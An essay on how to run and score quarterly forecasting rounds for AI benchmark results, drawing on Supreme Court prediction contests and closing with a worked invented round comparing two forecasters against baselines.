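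### Enough comparable outcomes

October Term 2025 produced 56 signed decisions and 495 votes, by Legalytics' count. That is too few to tell two good forecasters apart, but each new term adds more. FantasySCOTUS accumulated 425 cases over the six terms that Katz and colleagues studied.

The main constraint is a shortage of new models on which to test forecasts. Metaculus' *AI Technical Benchmarks* alone lists 66 questions, on tests such as MATH and QuALITY, but several benchmarks run on one model give little more evidence than one or two would. Benchmarks also become less useful for telling leading models apart as scores rise. GPT-3 scored about 43 percent on MMLU in 2020, and GPT-4 scored 86.4 percent in 2023. Many leading models have since scored in the high 80s, according to Sarma and colleagues.

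A mathematics score and a coding score can count as comparable outcomes if the forecaster's task is the same for both. Here the task is to take a known score and predict the best score three months later under the same test protocol. Sarma and colleagues discuss the view that AI abilities are "jagged", with expert performance in one field and elementary failures in another, and that no single quantity captures progress. The Court's cases are just as varied. A patent dispute and a voting-rights dispute have little in common except the Justices and the choice between affirming and reversing. Because only the task has to recur, new benchmarks can replace saturated ones without ending any forecaster's record.

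This addresses the concern about variety but doesn't increase the number of releases. Organisers could add a few outcomes each quarter by asking about each major developer's next model instead of the best score overall, but to get more than that they would have to wait for new releases.

### A baseline worth beating

Always predicting reversal is a simple and fairly demanding baseline for court forecasters, although the 2002 contest didn't report it. A recent competition about benchmarks shows the effect of using too weak a baseline.

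In AIMS's *The Predictive AI Evaluation Competition at NeurIPS 2026*, teams submit a program that estimates the chance that a given AI system will answer each question of a hidden benchmark correctly. The organisers gradually reveal up to 31 of the system's marked answers and average the program's Brier scores from six points along the way. A program that always answers 50 percent scores 0.25.

*Fast Bayesian Methods for Uncertainty Quantification in Sparse AI Evaluation* (Ergun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that a program smaller than eight kilobytes scored 24.6 percent below that. The program starts with an average success rate from public benchmarks, gives it the weight of two answers, and then adds the answers revealed so far. If the starting rate is 60 percent and the first three answers are all correct, the new estimate is (2 × 0.6 + 3) ÷ 5, or 84 percent.

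When Ergun and colleagues replayed the method on public data, it scored 0.2003. It scored slightly better, 0.1996, when every system started at 50 percent instead. The public history therefore added nothing on average, and the improvement over a constant 50 percent forecast came from counting the revealed answers. A program that does only this counting would be a fairer baseline.

Shan, Yang and Zhao (2026), in *How Much Do Language Models Already Know About AI Systems*, tried to predict a system's accuracy before seeing any answers. They asked Claude Opus 5.5 for an estimate based on the system's name, a few public facts and some sample questions. In trial runs of the competition, these estimates scored 0.199 on 39 pairs of systems and benchmarks, again compared with 0.25.

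They also compared language models with a baseline that always ranks the newer of two systems higher. For systems that the language models could have read about in training, they picked the better one 77 to 80 percent of the time, compared with 64 percent for the baseline. On eight benchmarks released after Claude's training data ended, Claude beat the baseline by only two percentage points, which could easily be chance. Memory of published results may explain some of the larger lead on the earlier systems. But newer systems also seem harder to rank, since a simple statistical model that used their names, developers and release dates did worse on them too.

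For forecasts of future scores, a recent trend takes the place of the release date, and some forecasts hardly differ from it. In Planned Obsolescence, Ajeya Cotra forecast that the top score on Epoch AI's index of general capability would be 169 at the end of 2026. The top score was 154 when she wrote and had been growing by 15.5 points a year, so another year of growth would bring it to 169.5. Because the two predictions are so close, the actual score will provide almost no evidence of whether she can forecast better than someone who simply extends the trend.

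The trend baseline has its own weakness, because organisers can choose the period and scale that make their contestants look good. They can avoid suspicion by publishing the calculation before the round opens and reporting several baselines. The choice of baseline made a large difference in the 2022 tournament. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that experts and superforecasters both did substantially better than educated members of the public, but that individual participants couldn't beat a rule that extended the trend.

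### Whether a good record carries over

The Court's slow turnover helps anyone who relies on past scores, but most forecasters don't take part for long enough to build up a useful record. Of the 7,284 FantasySCOTUS players in the study, only six took part in all six terms, and the average player took part in 1.09 terms.

A group's forecasts can be combined into one even if its members change. Katz and colleagues tested more than 275,000 ways of doing this, many of which gave more weight to forecasters with good earlier results. Each used only information from before the ruling. The best got 80.8 percent of cases right, though picking the best of so many inflates the figure.

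Benchmark forecasters face more frequent breaks, and a good record may not extend to the questions people care about most. Sarma and colleagues warn that someone can be well calibrated on short, precise questions and poorly calibrated on long-term, vague ones. Accuracy on benchmarks may not carry over even to other precise questions about the same year. In the AI 2025 survey, respondents came close on several benchmarks, but their median forecast for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI was $16 billion, and the result was $30.4 billion. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that only 58 percent of their 80 percent ranges contained the revenue result, compared with about 81 percent for the benchmarks.

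Forecasts can also change what they predict. Sarma and colleagues cite Moore's Law, which began as an observation about computer chips and became a schedule that manufacturers tried to keep. If a developer adopted a well-known benchmark forecast as its target, the forecaster's good score would partly reflect the forecast's influence on the developer. Court predictions can have a similar effect. Stiglitz worries that people who trust a prediction of defeat will settle, so courts never hear some cases that might have changed the law.

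These objections limit how far a forecaster's record should be generalised, but it may still be useful for the next round of similar questions. After several rounds, organisers can test this by checking whether the people who beat the trend in one round also tended to beat it in the next. If they didn't, past scores are a poor guide to whom to believe. Court forecasters could run the same check with consecutive terms.

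### Projects that already do part of this

Several projects have some of the features such a test needs. FantasySCOTUS has run the longest and opened its 17th season in October 2025, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Oyez! Oyez! Oyez! The October Term 2025 of FantasySCOTUS* (2025). ForecastBench, built by Zhang, Tetlock and colleagues, regularly renews a set of 1,000 questions whose answers are unknown when forecasters submit. The AI evaluation competition accepted code until November 20, 2026, according to AIMS's *The Predictive AI Evaluation Competition is open*.

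| Project | What it already has | What it lacks for this purpose |
|---|---|---|
| FantasySCOTUS | A new round every term, with clear outcomes | Questions about AI |
| AI 2025 and AI 2026 surveys | Dated forecasts of named benchmarks | More than one round a year |
| Longitudinal Expert AI Panel | Monthly surveys, with percentiles | The same benchmark questions each time |
| Metaculus series | Many public benchmark questions | A common schedule |
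| ForecastBench | Regularly renewed questions with unknown answers | A focus on benchmark scores |
| Predictive AI Evaluation Competition | Fixed test settings, hidden questions, a proper score | Outcomes that don't exist yet |

The Forecasting Research Institute revised *Introducing LEAP*, its announcement of the three-year expert panel project, after a critic found an error in how it had presented a question whose answer depended on other people's later judgement. A question about a measured score is less prone to this kind of confusion.

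Costa has proposed that every dated forecast come with a packet of six items:

- what exactly the forecast is about
- the benchmark version, and how it relates to earlier versions
- the model, software, tools, grader and computing budget
- the data behind any claimed trend, including what is missing
- how far the sources depend on one another
- a frozen plan for testing the method and scoring it properly

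This covers the evidence behind one forecast but doesn't provide a schedule of questions or a way to compare forecasters. Sarma and colleagues call for independent checks of influential forecasting models against outcomes, and argue that annual assessments may be too slow.

### A protocol for quarterly rounds

The steps below combine these pieces with the practice of court forecasters.

1. **Fix the docket.** On the first day of the quarter, organisers publish every question. They select benchmarks by a standing rule, such as all those that a named tester runs on major new models and on which the best score is below 90 percent. The 2002 contest set out to cover the Court's whole term, which kept the researchers from picking easy cases. A selection rule is new, because the Court publishes its own docket.

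2. **Freeze the test.** Each question names the benchmark version and the full test protocol. The tester also reruns a few old open-weight models every quarter, as Costa suggests. Those models can't change, so if their scores move by more than chance would explain, the test has changed. Court tests have no equivalent of this step.

3. **Collect forecasts in one week.** Forecasters give their 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles and the date of their latest information. If a major model comes out that week, organisers score the forecasts made before and after it separately. Closing early comes from the 2002 contest. So does a rule for statistical entrants, who must use one method throughout, just as the 2002 researchers applied "the same statistical model to every case", in the words of Washington University. Language models must also declare when their training data ended and whether they could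 search the web, which is new.

4. **Write the void rules.** A question is void if no eligible model gets a score by the deadline, or if the test changes before one does. The FantasySCOTUS study dropped cases that the parties settled or the Court dismissed, including *UBS v. Unión de Empleados*, which had drawn thousands of predictions. Organisers report how many questions were void, since a round that loses half its docket may no longer be representative.

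5. **Set three baselines.** These are no change, the recent trend and the median of the crowd's forecasts. Organisers fix the first two on opening day, with ranges based on how far each rule has missed in the past. Court researchers have used comparable rules, including the most common outcome of the last ten terms.

6. **Use a proper score.** Quantile loss suits forecasts of a number, whereas most court tests have counted correct predictions. Trading profits are a poor substitute. *Foresight Arena* cites an experiment in which six language models traded with real money for 57 days. All of them lost at least 16 percent on one prediction market, but the average loss on another was 1.1 percent.

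7. **Group results by model release.** Organisers average the losses on all questions that the same model settled, then average across releases. This adapts the practice of scoring a court case once instead of counting nine votes separately.

8. **Rescore on set dates.** The ranking uses the scores on display two weeks after the quarter ends. Organisers recalculate it after six and twelve months with any corrected scores and publish both versions. This step is new, because benchmark scores need correcting far more often than rulings do.

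### One invented round

Suppose Ana and Ben forecast the best score that any model released in the first quarter of 2027 will get on each of four invented benchmarks. The table gives their percentiles and the medians of a crowd of other forecasters.

| Benchmark | Best score so far | Ana | Ben | Crowd median | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 50 | 52 / 60 / 72 | 48 / 55 / 62 | 50 / 57 / 67 | 66 (model X) |
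| Coding | 60 | 60 / 68 / 78 | 59 / 64 / 70 | 59 / 66 / 75 | 72 (model X) |
| Computer use | 40 | 42 / 50 / 62 | 41 / 47 / 55 | 41 / 48 / 56 | 46 (model Y) |
| Biology | 70 | 70 / 76 / 84 | 68 / 72 / 78 | 69 / 74 / 81 | Void |

The forecasting question on the biology benchmark is void because the tester replaced 40 of the benchmark's questions in February, before scoring any new model. A model later scored 82 on the revised version. Ana would like that score to count, since her median of 76 was closer than Ben's 72, but the rule that voids the question was in place before either of them knew whom it would help.

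The "no change" baseline uses the best score so far as its median. The trend baseline adds the recent quarterly gain to that score, which was 6 points in mathematics, 5 in coding and 8 in computer use. To keep the arithmetic simple, each baseline's range extends 8 points on either side of its median.

Ana's quantile losses in mathematics are 1.4, 3.0 and 0.6 for her three percentiles, or 5.0 in total. The other losses are calculated the same way.

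| | Mathematics | Coding | Computer use | Average over questions | Average over releases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 5.0 | 3.8 | 4.0 | 4.27 | 4.20 |
| Ben | 10.9 | 7.1 | 1.9 | 6.63 | 5.45 |
| No change | 17.6 | 11.6 | 4.6 | 11.27 | 9.60 |
| Trend | 8.6 | 5.1 | 2.6 | 5.43 | 4.73 |
| Crowd median | 6.2 | 4.6 | 2.5 | 4.43 | 3.95 |

Ana scores better than the crowd when every question counts equally, but worse when the results are grouped by release. Model X was stronger than most people expected, but Ana had expected large gains, and she gets credit twice in the simple average for being right about that one model. The organisers had committed to grouping, so the ranking is based on the last column.

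In June, the tester finds mistakes in the coding answer key and lowers model X's score from 72 to 69. At the six-month rescoring, Ana's average falls to 3.83 and Ben's to 4.58. The crowd is still first, followed by Ana, the trend, Ben and "no change".

In this round, Ana and Ben both beat "no change", only Ana beat the trend, and neither beat the crowd. These results describe only the three questions that counted. They don't establish that Ana is the better forecaster, because she did better on model X and Ben did better on model Y. Even if she had done better on both, she would do so by chance a quarter of the time if the two were equally good.

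Suppose Ana would beat Ben on 70 percent of releases. If the organisers counted only wins, they would need about 50 independent releases for an 80 percent chance of detecting her advantage with a conventional test. At two releases a quarter, that would take more than six years. Asking about each major developer's next model might provide eight releases a quarter and cut the wait to about a year and a half, or somewhat longer if the developers' results tend to rise and fall together.
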